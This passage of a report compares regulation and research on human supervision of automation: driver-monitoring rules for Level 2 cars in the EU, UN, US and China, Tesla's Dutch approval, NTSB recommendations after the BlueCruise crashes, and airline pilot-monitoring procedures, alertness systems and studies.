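Supporters can reply that the regulation limits what the warning system does with data. The system must not identify the driver, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work. The parent law, Regulation 2019/2144, also forbids giving those data to third parties and requires the system to delete them immediately after processing. But these limits apply only to the distraction warning. If a carmaker wants to use the same camera for something else, general data protection law governs that use, and the driver's consent may be enough to permit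 it.

Deleting all the data would also make crashes harder to explain. Investigators could reconstruct the two BlueCruise crashes partly because Ford's system had saved gaze readings and an image of each driver. A record of when the car gave alerts, without pictures, would preserve some evidence and reveal much less about the driver.

The other common objection is that the warning annoys drivers. They can switch it off, but it comes back the next time they start the car. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum, and the official test checks only whether the system misses distraction. Since even an accurate detector can give a false alert every hour, some drivers may well start each trip by switching the system off.

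The test also demands little of the camera. It requires only one test driver, who wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. Manufacturers must supply their own evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers.

### Hands and eyes under UN Regulation 171

A car may automatically turn off its distraction warning while a Level 2 system that has its own suitable driver monitoring is running. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for that monitoring. It applies in the EU and other places that use the UN's vehicle approval system. The United States and China do not use that system.

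The original version took effect in September 2024 and requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car has five seconds to request that they hold it, or ten if it can confirm that their eyes are on the road. For a driver who keeps looking away, the latest permitted times are as follows:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 130 km/h |
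|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 180 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin its response to an unavailable driver | 650 m |

At 100 km/h (62 mph), a car must warn someone driving by hand after they have looked into their lap for 3.5 seconds. With the automation on, it can wait up to five seconds before the first alert. The longer limit makes some sense because the car holds its lane in the meantime, but drivers also tend to look away more when the automation is on.

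The main timings of the Mach-E in San Antonio would have met these limits. The 0.2-second forward glance that reset its timer also matches Regulation 171's minimum for counting a driver as attentive again, though the regulation also requires the look to be long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances. The regulation sets no number of glances or total time, so how strict this requirement is depends largely on the approval authority's judgment.

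The lockout rule is also lenient, because manufacturers must disable the system for the rest of the trip only if a driver's prolonged inattention triggers the car's emergency response more than once. According to the regulation's introduction, current systems cannot directly detect daydreaming.

### How hands-free driving came in

The first version of Regulation 171 left the paragraphs on hands-free driving blank, for later amendments to fill. By June 2026, authorities could approve hands-free systems for motorways, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026).

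A further set of amendments, the 02 series, would allow hands-free driving in more situations and let the car start more manoeuvres by itself. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. According to the January minutes, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway's delegate welcomed the draft's better driver monitoring but worried that the extensions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier versions were safe enough before amending them again.

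The head of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous set. That explains the fast pace of the amendments but does not answer the question about evidence. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, reports in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the United Kingdom and Japan have asked for a pause in this rule-making.

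### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that drivers in Europe can use hands-free on ordinary roads as well as motorways. Existing rules did not fully cover it, so RDW used an EU exemption for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. Ford's BlueCruise entered Europe through the same exemption, but only for motorways.

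The car monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. RDW's approvals manager said that a driver holding a phone quickly gets a warning, and that drivers who ignore warnings are in some cases locked out of the system for a week (Autoblog.nl's *Moet je niet juist meer opletten met Tesla FSD aan?*). A week's lockout goes well beyond the minimum in Regulation 171.

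RDW at first said that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked what evidence supported this claim and how the car judges whether a driver's hands are available. In June, NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW to be misleading marketing.

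Autoblog.nl's *RDW fileert kritiek op Tesla FSD* reports RDW's reply that its own experts had checked Tesla's analysis and that it had tested the system for more than 3,000 hours. By then RDW was calling the system "at least as safe" as other driver assistance, a weaker claim than it had made in April. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without a noteworthy incident.

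That distance is too short to show much about serious crashes. At the 2025 US death rate, 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) of ordinary driving would lead to about 0.16 deaths, so having none is unsurprising. The figure also depends on what RDW counts as noteworthy. RDW provides a more useful safeguard by requiring monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones, and by assessing software updates before Tesla releases them.

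Traficom raised a more specific concern about hands-free driving. Before taking over, the driver must move their hands to a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the traffic. In June the agency was also examining a setting that let drivers go up to 50% over the detected speed limit.

### Stricter monitoring in November

For Europe, Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and, after negotiations with Germany, cut the speed allowance from 50% to 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

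Playtech.ro's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* reports that the Dutch regulator RDW approved stricter monitoring of Tesla drivers on 16 November 2026. Drivers will get warnings earlier, and distraction during a manoeuvre will count as a full violation. They must also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where the law allows such speeds. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, RDW said its tests of the update found no negative consequences.

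Earlier warnings should help most, since they apply at any speed. The hands-on rule will seldom apply, because few European roads outside Germany have limits above 130 km/h and Germany has not approved the system nationally. Drivers can still keep their hands off the wheel on a 100 km/h road with bends and oncoming traffic, where Traficom's concern about reaching for the wheel is most serious.

Twelve EU countries now allow the system, including Finland and Italy. A committee of member states may vote on approval for the whole EU on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population, and the twelve represent only 28.6%, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany supports EU approval, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the EU rejects it, the Dutch approval would lapse after six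 months and so would the other national approvals, according to the Danish road authority. If the EU accepts it, the Commission must adapt its rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other carmakers could then use the same rules.

### Looser reminders in the United States

US drivers have been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed with Tesla's system since 2024, when the company made the cabin camera its main check on drivers. Tesla relaxed its reminders in the United States while Europe was getting earlier warnings, according to UA.News, citing the electric-car news site Electrek.

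In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. In December, when an owner asked whether the latest software version permitted texting, he replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and Tesla's terms leave responsibility with the driver. A driver who believes Musk could reasonably think that the car will decide when it is safe to look away, as a Level 3 system does.

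NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain several marketing claims, including Musk's post about texting, as part of its examination of crashes involving the system in poor visibility. NHTSA is also investigating whether the system breaks traffic laws, for example by running red lights. These inquiries can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds a safety defect, but the agency has no driver-monitoring standard to test the car against. The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems, as the NTSB noted when it announced its findings on the BlueCruise crashes.

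### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB can investigate crashes and recommend changes, but it cannot order them. Its six new recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, made in March 2026, would fill some of these gaps.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that suit what each system can do |
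| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes it must report |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record when the automation was available and in use, what alerts the driver got and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that limits disengagement, complacency and misuse |
| Ford | Improve driver monitoring in new vehicles |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit excessive speeding in new vehicles |

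The NTSB recommends the same three improvements in driver monitoring to both NHTSA and Ford. The system should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alert drivers through more than one sense from the first warning. The first change would address the pattern in San Antonio, and the second would address what probably caused the wrong gaze reading in Philadelphia. Neither Regulation 171 nor the EU's distraction rule limits accumulated glances. The NTSB does not specify times in seconds, so NHTSA would still have to choose them.

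The board also repeated its call for all new vehicles to have technology that can prevent or limit driving when it detects alcohol impairment. That technology could have mattered more in Philadelphia than any change to the gaze timer.

All of the equipment recommendations apply to new vehicles. Detecting a phone may well need another camera, which would be hard to add to an older car, but Ford could use a software update to increase how long a driver must look ahead to reset a timer. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, or by mid-July.

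### China's own standard

China is writing its own mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. The industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's delegate said the country was still developing the standard and following Regulation 171 closely.

The two may still differ in where they let drivers go hands-free. In May 2026, UN negotiators discussed a "highway-like road" category, meant to extend some motorway provisions to similar roads. China's expert objected that the category does not fit China's road classification. A carmaker selling the same car in both markets might then need different maps of hands-free roads, as well as different driver-monitoring software.

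## How do airline crews stay ready while the autopilot flies?

Rules for cars mostly specify how soon the car must warn an inattentive driver. Airlines rely far more on procedures, which set out what the two pilots must do, say and check at particular moments. Some airliners also prompt the crew, but only after about half an hour without any input from them.

### What the automation controls

An airliner's automation consists of several systems that pilots can switch on separately.

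| System | What it does | What the pilots enter |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the control surfaces to turn, climb, descend or fly level | Targets such as a heading or an altitude |
| Autothrottle | Adjusts engine thrust | A speed or a thrust setting |
| Flight management computer | Calculates the route, climb and descent, and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle | The route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds |
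| Flight director | Shows a pilot how far to bank and pitch to meet the targets | The same targets as for the autopilot |

For most of a flight, the autopilot follows the route in the flight management computer. When an air traffic controller asks for a change, the pilots usually enter it on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and small numeric displays below the windscreen.

Pilots also choose a mode, which determines how the automation reaches a target. In one climb mode, the engines hold a steady climb thrust and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb and the autothrottle must provide enough thrust to maintain speed. At high altitude the engines may not produce enough thrust, so the aircraft can lose speed while the autopilot keeps it climbing.

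The flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels on each pilot's main screen, shows which modes are controlling thrust, direction and height. The autopilot knobs show only what a pilot asked for, so pilots should check the labels after every selection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives airlines this advice in its circular *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017).

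### Climbing from 10,000 to 13,000 feet

At any moment, one pilot is the "pilot flying," who controls the flight path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the "pilot monitoring," who checks the flight path and usually handles the radio. The captain and first officer can each take either role.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb from 10,000 to 13,000 feet with the autopilot on. The steps below are based on the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a working group of airlines, pilots' unions, researchers and others. The wording and division of tasks vary between airlines.

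| Stage | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance arrives | Listens to the radio | Repeats the altitude to the controller |
| Setting the altitude | Turns the knob to 13,000, then points to the number and confirms it | Points to the number and confirms it |
| Starting the climb | Selects the climb mode, then reads the new mode aloud from the display | Checks the mode and that the aircraft is climbing |
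| Passing 12,000 feet | Calls "1,000 to go" and the mode expected next | Calls the present altitude and the target |
| Levelling off | Calls "ALT HOLD", the mode that holds the altitude | Checks that the aircraft stays at 13,000 feet |

Repeating the clearance lets the controller catch a misheard number. The Flight Safety Foundation's *ALAR Briefing Note 3-2* (2009) also recommends that each pilot state the altitude they heard before pointing to the altitude window. This is a better check than agreeing with a number the other pilot has already set.

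The briefing note cites an analysis of altitude deviations, which are errors of at least 300 feet, by the FAA and the airline USAir. In nearly 40% of the deviations, the crew had set 11,000 feet after a clearance to 10,000, or the reverse. Controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so this mistake can put two aircraft at the same height. The note reports that several airlines significantly reduced deviations with programmes built on such checks, but it gives no figures.

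When the pilot flying steers by hand, the pilot monitoring turns the knobs and selects the modes so that the pilot flying can concentrate on controlling the aircraft.

A second check helps most when the two pilots make mistakes independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each pilot misses 1% of wrong settings. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of wrong settings will get past both pilots. But if they expect the same clearance, and one misses 30% of the errors the other missed, 0.3% will get past both, or 30 times as many. This is why it matters that each pilot says what they heard.

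### Speaking up and taking over

The pilot monitoring also has to act on what they see. During a landing approach, for example, they might call "one dot high", meaning an instrument shows the aircraft slightly above its proper descent path. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to that path.

The FAA suggests that when the pilot flying does not respond to two calls in a row, the airline's procedures may require the other pilot to take over. In its example, the other pilot announces "I have control, going around" and breaks off the landing. The rule covers both a distracted pilot and one who has quietly become incapacitated.

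A deviation call is a much better test of attention than a prompt to touch a steering wheel, because the pilot flying has to correct the flight path and the other pilot can see whether the correction works. But the call depends on the other pilot noticing the problem and being willing to mention it.

A first officer may hesitate to correct a captain. To make corrections easier, the Flight Safety Foundation recommends that the pilot flying explain the plan in advance and ask for a reminder if the aircraft departs from it. It also suggests that pilots thank each other for corrections and announce their own errors, for example, "I'm 10 knots slow, correcting."

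### Who is watching the autopilot?

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying", which described only what that person was not doing. Many changed the term to "pilot monitoring" in the early 2000s. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group considered the new term better but still misleading, because it could suggest that the pilot flying does not monitor. The group looked for new names for both roles but gave up.

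Both pilots have to watch the flight path, even when the autopilot is on. If the pilot flying needs to do something distracting, the FAA advises handing over control to the other pilot first. The pilots agree on the change aloud and briefly review what the aircraft is doing, so that neither assumes the other is flying.

The FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) says every pilot must know the current and intended flight path and be fully able to fly it by hand. FAA circulars are advisory, but a US regulation requires the pilot who is not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's procedures.

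An airline's own procedures can distract its pilots. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. This occupied one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive a new radio frequency or altitude. The airline dropped the announcement after reviewing its procedures.

Callouts have a similar drawback. Calling out every mode change works well until the crew gets busy and starts skipping calls. Some airlines therefore require a call only when the change is unexpected or comes at a critical time, such as during an abandoned landing. This reduces routine talk, but silence can then mean either that everything is normal or that nobody looked.

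### When to watch most closely

Nobody can watch every instrument with full attention for ten hours. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that crews monitor more closely during "areas of vulnerability", the parts of a flight where the aircraft is more likely to leave its intended path or where the consequences of leaving it would be worse.

| Vulnerability | When | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Turns, speed changes, the start of a climb or descent, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, flight near the ground, taxiing across a runway | Wait if possible, otherwise the pilot monitoring does them quickly |
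| Medium | The rest of a climb or descent, other flight below 10,000 feet, most taxiing | The pilot monitoring does essential ones |
| Low | Level cruise above 10,000 feet, or stopped with the parking brake set | Either pilot may do them, but not both at once |

Under the guide, pilots should look at the instruments as often as they would if they were flying the same manoeuvre by hand, whether that is level cruise, a turn or the start of a descent. The guide includes no figures for how often that is, which makes the advice hard to enforce.

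Crews also plan work for quieter times. For example, they can discuss the landing before they begin the descent so that they do not have to study charts near the ground. If an unexpected task comes up at a bad moment, they can slow down or ask the controller for a holding pattern to gain time.

The US "sterile cockpit" rule bans distracting activities such as eating, chatting and reading unrelated material during taxi, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests applying the same restriction to the last 1,000 feet before levelling off at any height. A separate US rule bars pilots at the controls from using phones and laptops for personal purposes throughout the flight.

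Most of these measures help least in cruise, when staying attentive is hardest. The aircraft rarely changes altitude or mode, so crews have few callouts to make. The guide compares monitoring in cruise to watching paint dry, though cruise counts as low vulnerability because crews usually have time to correct a problem.

Pilots also get little feedback when their attention slips while the autopilot is flying. The autopilot nearly always levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude, even if neither pilot is watching, whereas a pilot who loses concentration while landing by hand finds out immediately.

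The main figures supporting the guide come from observers who sat in on airline flights. Crews they rated poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking mismanaged three times as many errors as crews they rated good or outstanding. This does not prove that better monitoring caused the difference, because tired or overloaded crews may both monitor and handle errors badly. Observers may also have given lower monitoring ratings to crews they had just seen make mistakes.

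### Practice by hand and in the simulator

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to pilots. According to the FAA, they fly by hand for only a small part of each flight on average, usually the take-off and landing. The FAA wants airlines to encourage more manual flying, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time.

The captain should decide when flying by hand is sensible, given the weather, traffic, fatigue and the aircraft's condition. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them.

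Pilots can practise different skills by switching off different systems. A pilot who switches off only the autopilot practises handling the controls but still gets steering cues from the flight director and speed control from the autothrottle. Switching off all three means the pilot also has to work out the right pitch, bank and thrust, which is better preparation for losing several systems at once.

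Long-haul pilots get fewer chances to practise because their schedules include fewer take-offs and landings, which they share with extra crew members. The FAA therefore asks airlines to make sure these pilots get regular practice at the controls as well as in the simulator.

Crews use simulators to practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in a real aircraft. Under the traditional US schedule, captains have a check or training session about every six months and first officers about once a year, though many airlines use approved programmes with different intervals. Crews must fly some exercises by hand, including an engine failure on take-off, recovery from a stall and flight with unreliable airspeed readings.

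Pilots may do well in a familiar exercise only because they have learned it. The FAA recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from a controller. Surprises also test whether pilots can understand a new situation, which matters because accident and incident reports often link manual-flying errors in abnormal situations to poor thinking skills.

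Pilots also need to practice monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation says that airlines have traditionally told pilots what to monitor but given them little guidance on how. It suggests that airlines ask how often their examiners fail a pilot for poor monitoring. If examiners almost never do, pilots have little reason to think that monitoring matters.

### Duty limits and controlled rest

Procedures cannot keep an exhausted pilot alert, so regulators also limit working hours. US rules for passenger airlines generally limit a two-pilot crew to eight or nine hours of flying in one duty period, depending on when it starts. Before that period, pilots must have ten hours off duty, including the chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Longer flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting away from the controls.

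A pilot returning from a break gets a briefing on the state of the aircraft and the controller's latest instructions. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that the returning pilot also check pitch and power, repeat any altitude limits and confirm new clearances. Another pilot keeps flying in the meantime, so the returning pilot has time to understand the situation.

Some countries also permit controlled rest, in which one pilot takes a planned nap in their seat during quiet cruise while the other flies. European guidance limits the rest period to 45 minutes to keep the pilot from falling into deep sleep. It then allows 20 minutes for grogginess to pass before that pilot takes control. The FAA has long declined to authorise the practice for US airlines.

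In controlled rest, one pilot takes a planned nap while the other flies without a second person checking. The argument for it is that a tired pilot may otherwise fall asleep without telling anyone, when the other pilot may be drowsy too. Planning the nap makes clear who has to stay awake.

### A prompt after half an hour

Some Boeing airliners have a timed prompt in case both pilots stop responding. According to *Crew Alertness Monitor*, a manual extract posted on a German aviation forum, the flight management computer detects when a pilot uses certain cockpit switches or presses the button to speak on the radio. After 37 minutes with no such action, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears.

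If the crew still does nothing, the message escalates from an advisory to a caution and then a warning. The crew can clear it by using any monitored switch. A pilot writing in Air Facts Journal gives the interval as 30 minutes and says the later stages are a flashing red message with a siren, then the stick shaker. The stick shaker rattles the control column and normally warns of an approaching stall. The two intervals may come from different aircraft or airline settings.

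At 900 km/h (560 mph), an airliner covers 450 km in 30 minutes. It makes sense for an alertness monitor to wait that long only because the aircraft is normally on a planned route, controllers are keeping other traffic away, and two pilots should be awake. As with a locomotive alerter, a pilot can respond to the monitor without checking where the aircraft is going.

The patent *Flight Crew Response Monitor* (1993) proposed software that would monitor the crew and also detect when the aircraft left its planned route or vertical profile. In a related patent of the same name, the software runs about once a second. It checks for crew activity only in cruise, but checks for route deviations whenever the aircraft is following a computed route.

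One version of the patented system would also sound an alert if the aircraft passed the point where it should begin its descent and the crew had done nothing for about ten minutes. This alert is better timed than one based on the clock alone, because it comes when a pilot has something to do. However, the patent does not show that airlines use every part of the system.

Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics for smaller aircraft, has a stricter check for pilots flying alone. In some aircraft, its system looks for signs of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can leave a pilot confused or unconscious. If the pilot has not used the controls for a while at high altitude, the screen shows a message to check whether they are alert. If the pilot does not respond to the message or the warnings that follow, the autopilot descends to where there is more oxygen.

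The descent gives the pilot a chance to recover. Garmin's Autoland, available on some aircraft, can choose an airport and land there, and in some circumstances it activates without anyone pressing a button. The aircraft can therefore land even if the pilot never responds, as long as the equipment works and a suitable runway is within reach.

### Monitoring wrists and eyes

A sleeping pilot also moves less, so tracking movement could be another way to detect sleep. Research published by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, recorded the wrist movements of people trying to stay awake during flights. Lack of movement revealed sleep lasting more than four to five minutes but could not detect sleepiness.

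A wrist alarm could prevent a long sleep, but the pilot might already be groggy when it went off. UK CAA research also proposed a monitor based on eye movements, which are much more sensitive to sleepiness, so it could warn the pilot earlier. The wrist device would be simpler and less intrusive.

The pilots' federation IFALPA distinguishes measuring fatigue from monitoring activity in *Fatigue measuring equipment and Pilot Activity Monitoring* (2014). Fatigue measures include wrist recorders, reaction tests and pilots' own ratings of how tired they feel. Activity monitors warn pilots who have stopped using the aircraft's systems. Airlines mostly use fatigue measurements to find out which work schedules leave pilots short of sleep, which helps on later flights but does not alert tired pilots during the current one.

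Airliners generally do not have the cameras that many new cars use to check where the driver is looking. Some airlines have tried eye tracking in simulators, where it can show an instructor whether a pilot checked the mode display after pressing a button. The instructor can then ask the pilot what the label on the display meant.

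## How well have trained crews monitored their autopilots?

Airline travel became far safer during the decades when automation took over most of the flying, despite any problems pilots had in supervising it. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a roughly 39-fold drop.

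Automation deserves some of the credit, because an autopilot holds a course more precisely than a tired pilot and doesn't lose its place on a chart. But over the same decades airlines also gained more reliable engines, warnings of terrain and other aircraft, realistic simulators and training in teamwork. No group of airlines kept flying by hand for comparison, so automation's separate effect is hard to measure.

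The timing also suggests that other causes mattered. According to the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US passenger death rate fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88. That 57% fall came before highly automated airliners such as the Airbus A320 and Boeing 747-400 were in wide use.

### Mistakes that the other pilot did not catch

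The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions, and identified 302 errors by crew members. Seventy of these were failures to catch or challenge a colleague's mistake, and 31 of the 37 accidents (84%) involved at least one such failure. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the colleague's mistake as a cause of the accident.

The 84% comes only from accidents, so it doesn't show how often monitoring fails overall. Suppose pilots make 10,000 potentially fatal errors and their colleagues catch 99% of them. Only the other 100 can lead to an accident, so investigators would find a monitoring failure in every resulting accident, even though monitoring had caught 99% of the errors.

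The records also did not show whether the second pilot missed the mistake or noticed it and kept quiet. Poor decisions seem especially hard to challenge. They made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of those that went unchallenged. Many of these decisions were failures to act, such as a captain continuing a bad approach instead of breaking it off. A first officer may see the problem but keep waiting for the captain to correct it, because there is no obvious moment to speak up.

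None of the aircraft had the most advanced cockpit automation of the time. The review is therefore better evidence of how well pilots check each other than of how well they watch an autopilot.

### Sixty routine flights

Dismukes and Berman studied ordinary airline flights for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010). Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the airline's procedures.

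| Type of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Other procedures | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

In the 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of these deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. But 44 deviations, an average of more than one per flight, left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or an incorrect system setting.

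The landing approaches were more worrying. On 11 flights the aircraft did not meet the airline's limits for a stable approach, which cover speed, descent path and other measures. Eight of those crews continued past the point where they should have broken off. All eight stabilised the aircraft before landing, but one did so only 200 feet above the ground.

Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, a rate they consider typical of skilled work. As an example, they cite one airline's checklists, which contain 197 items. At 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, crews would deviate on 1.6% of those items. Each item gives pilots several chances to deviate, so the rate per opportunity would be lower, which makes the estimate plausible for checklists.

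Pilots omitted the "1,000 feet to go" call, or made it only after an automatic chime, 137 times, an average of 2.3 per flight. If a typical flight levelled off six times, which is only a guess, crews missed the call or made it late nearly 40% of the time. Omitting the call matters only on the rare flight when someone has set the wrong altitude.

Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12.1% of the captain's. First officers' reluctance to correct captains probably explains some of this difference. Captains may also notice more because they tend to have more experience. The study doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Each flight had a single observer, so nobody could check his judgement. The crews also knew he was there, so they may have been more careful than usual.

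### Pilots often miss a change of mode

Crews also have to check the mode labels on their main screens, which show what the automation is doing. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) appears to describe the design of the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, one at a time, with an experimenter as the other pilot. At three points, the researchers artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice.

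The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. They often did not check that the mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Some looked at a new label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Poor displays and gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complicated modes contributed to these failures.

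According to a 2004 Boeing report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display highlights them.

An unnoticed change of autopilot mode can quickly take an aircraft off its path. In a simulator test by Johnson and Pritchett (*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, 2007), 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, the experimenter secretly switched to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice this until the aircraft was well below its proper path.

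### Is it enough to look at the right instrument?

Research has not found one right pattern for looking at the instruments that pilots could be taught. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) compares several eye-tracking studies. In one, the four best of 20 Airbus pilots spent more time than the others looking at the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) while flying an approach by hand. In another, ten Boeing 737 pilots flew with the autopilot on, and the five who looked at attitude more performed worse, continuing an approach that they should have abandoned.

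These results may not conflict, because a pilot who is steering always needs to know the plane's attitude, while one supervising an autopilot may learn more from other displays. A third study examined 12 crews who unexpectedly had to break off a landing. The best pilots in the monitoring role spent 19% of their time looking at airspeed, compared with less than 12% in the other crews.

Mumaw and colleagues argue that monitoring means comparing a reading with what it should be. Their example is an altimeter, which a pilot must adjust for the local air pressure. If the pilot enters 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22, the aircraft is 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The display looks normal, so looking at it more often will not reveal the mistake. A pilot who checked the weather earlier and expected a pressure near 29.2 is much more likely to notice it.

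Two pilots can also watch the same instruments at the same time, which leaves others unwatched. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 crews. His results suggest that this overlap may account for some of what investigators call inadequate monitoring.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

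Eye tracking cannot show whether a pilot is thinking about the flight, so Casner and Schooler (2014) interrupted pilots from time to time to ask what was on their minds. The 18 airline pilots in their study, *Thoughts in Flight*, flew a 747-400 simulator with two levels of automation.

With more automation, the share of pilots' thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while the share about the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%. Automation is meant to produce this shift. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of pilots' thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7% when things were going badly. The share of unrelated thoughts was highest, at 25%, when pilots weren't interacting with the automation.

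Some of this daydreaming is harmless, because a pilot in steady cruise can think about dinner for a minute and still check the fuel on time. In a second study, *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler gave airline pilots routine monitoring duties to see whether they daydream only when it won't interfere with their monitoring. The pilots often waited for quiet moments to daydream, but when none came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things they should have checked.

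Unlike Mackworth's observers, these pilots did not get steadily worse over time. Frequent interruptions from other tasks may have refreshed their attention but also caused many of their misses. Pilots failed in both busy and quiet cockpits, but for different reasons.

### Which skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and others (2014) tested Bainbridge's other worry, that people who supervise a machine lose the skills needed to take over from it. They had 16 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator in routine and unusual situations, and varied how much automation the pilots had.

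The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying by hand. Without the moving map, some lost track of their position or the next step of the route. Some also did not recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

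This makes sense if people retain well-practised movements for a long time but lose planning and diagnostic skills unless they keep using them. Flying a few landings by hand would then maintain only some of the skills a pilot needs in an emergency. However, the study included only 16 pilots and compared their skills at one time instead of following them over years.

### Northwest 188: an hour without a radio call

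On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines A320 was carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis at 37,000 feet. The pilots had their laptops out and were discussing the airline's new system for choosing work schedules. They were out of contact with air traffic control for about an hour and 17 minutes and flew more than 100 miles (160 km) past Minneapolis. They realised this only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

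The NTSB attributed the incident to the crew's failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight after unrelated conversation and activities distracted them. The main safeguard was the second pilot, but the same conversation absorbed both pilots, so neither was free to notice that the other had stopped watching. The airline already banned personal laptops in the cockpit, but both pilots were using them and no one else could enforce the ban in flight.

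The autopilot worked correctly throughout, which made the lapse easy to miss. A timed prompt like Boeing's could have helped, but only if neither pilot had touched a monitored switch in the meantime.

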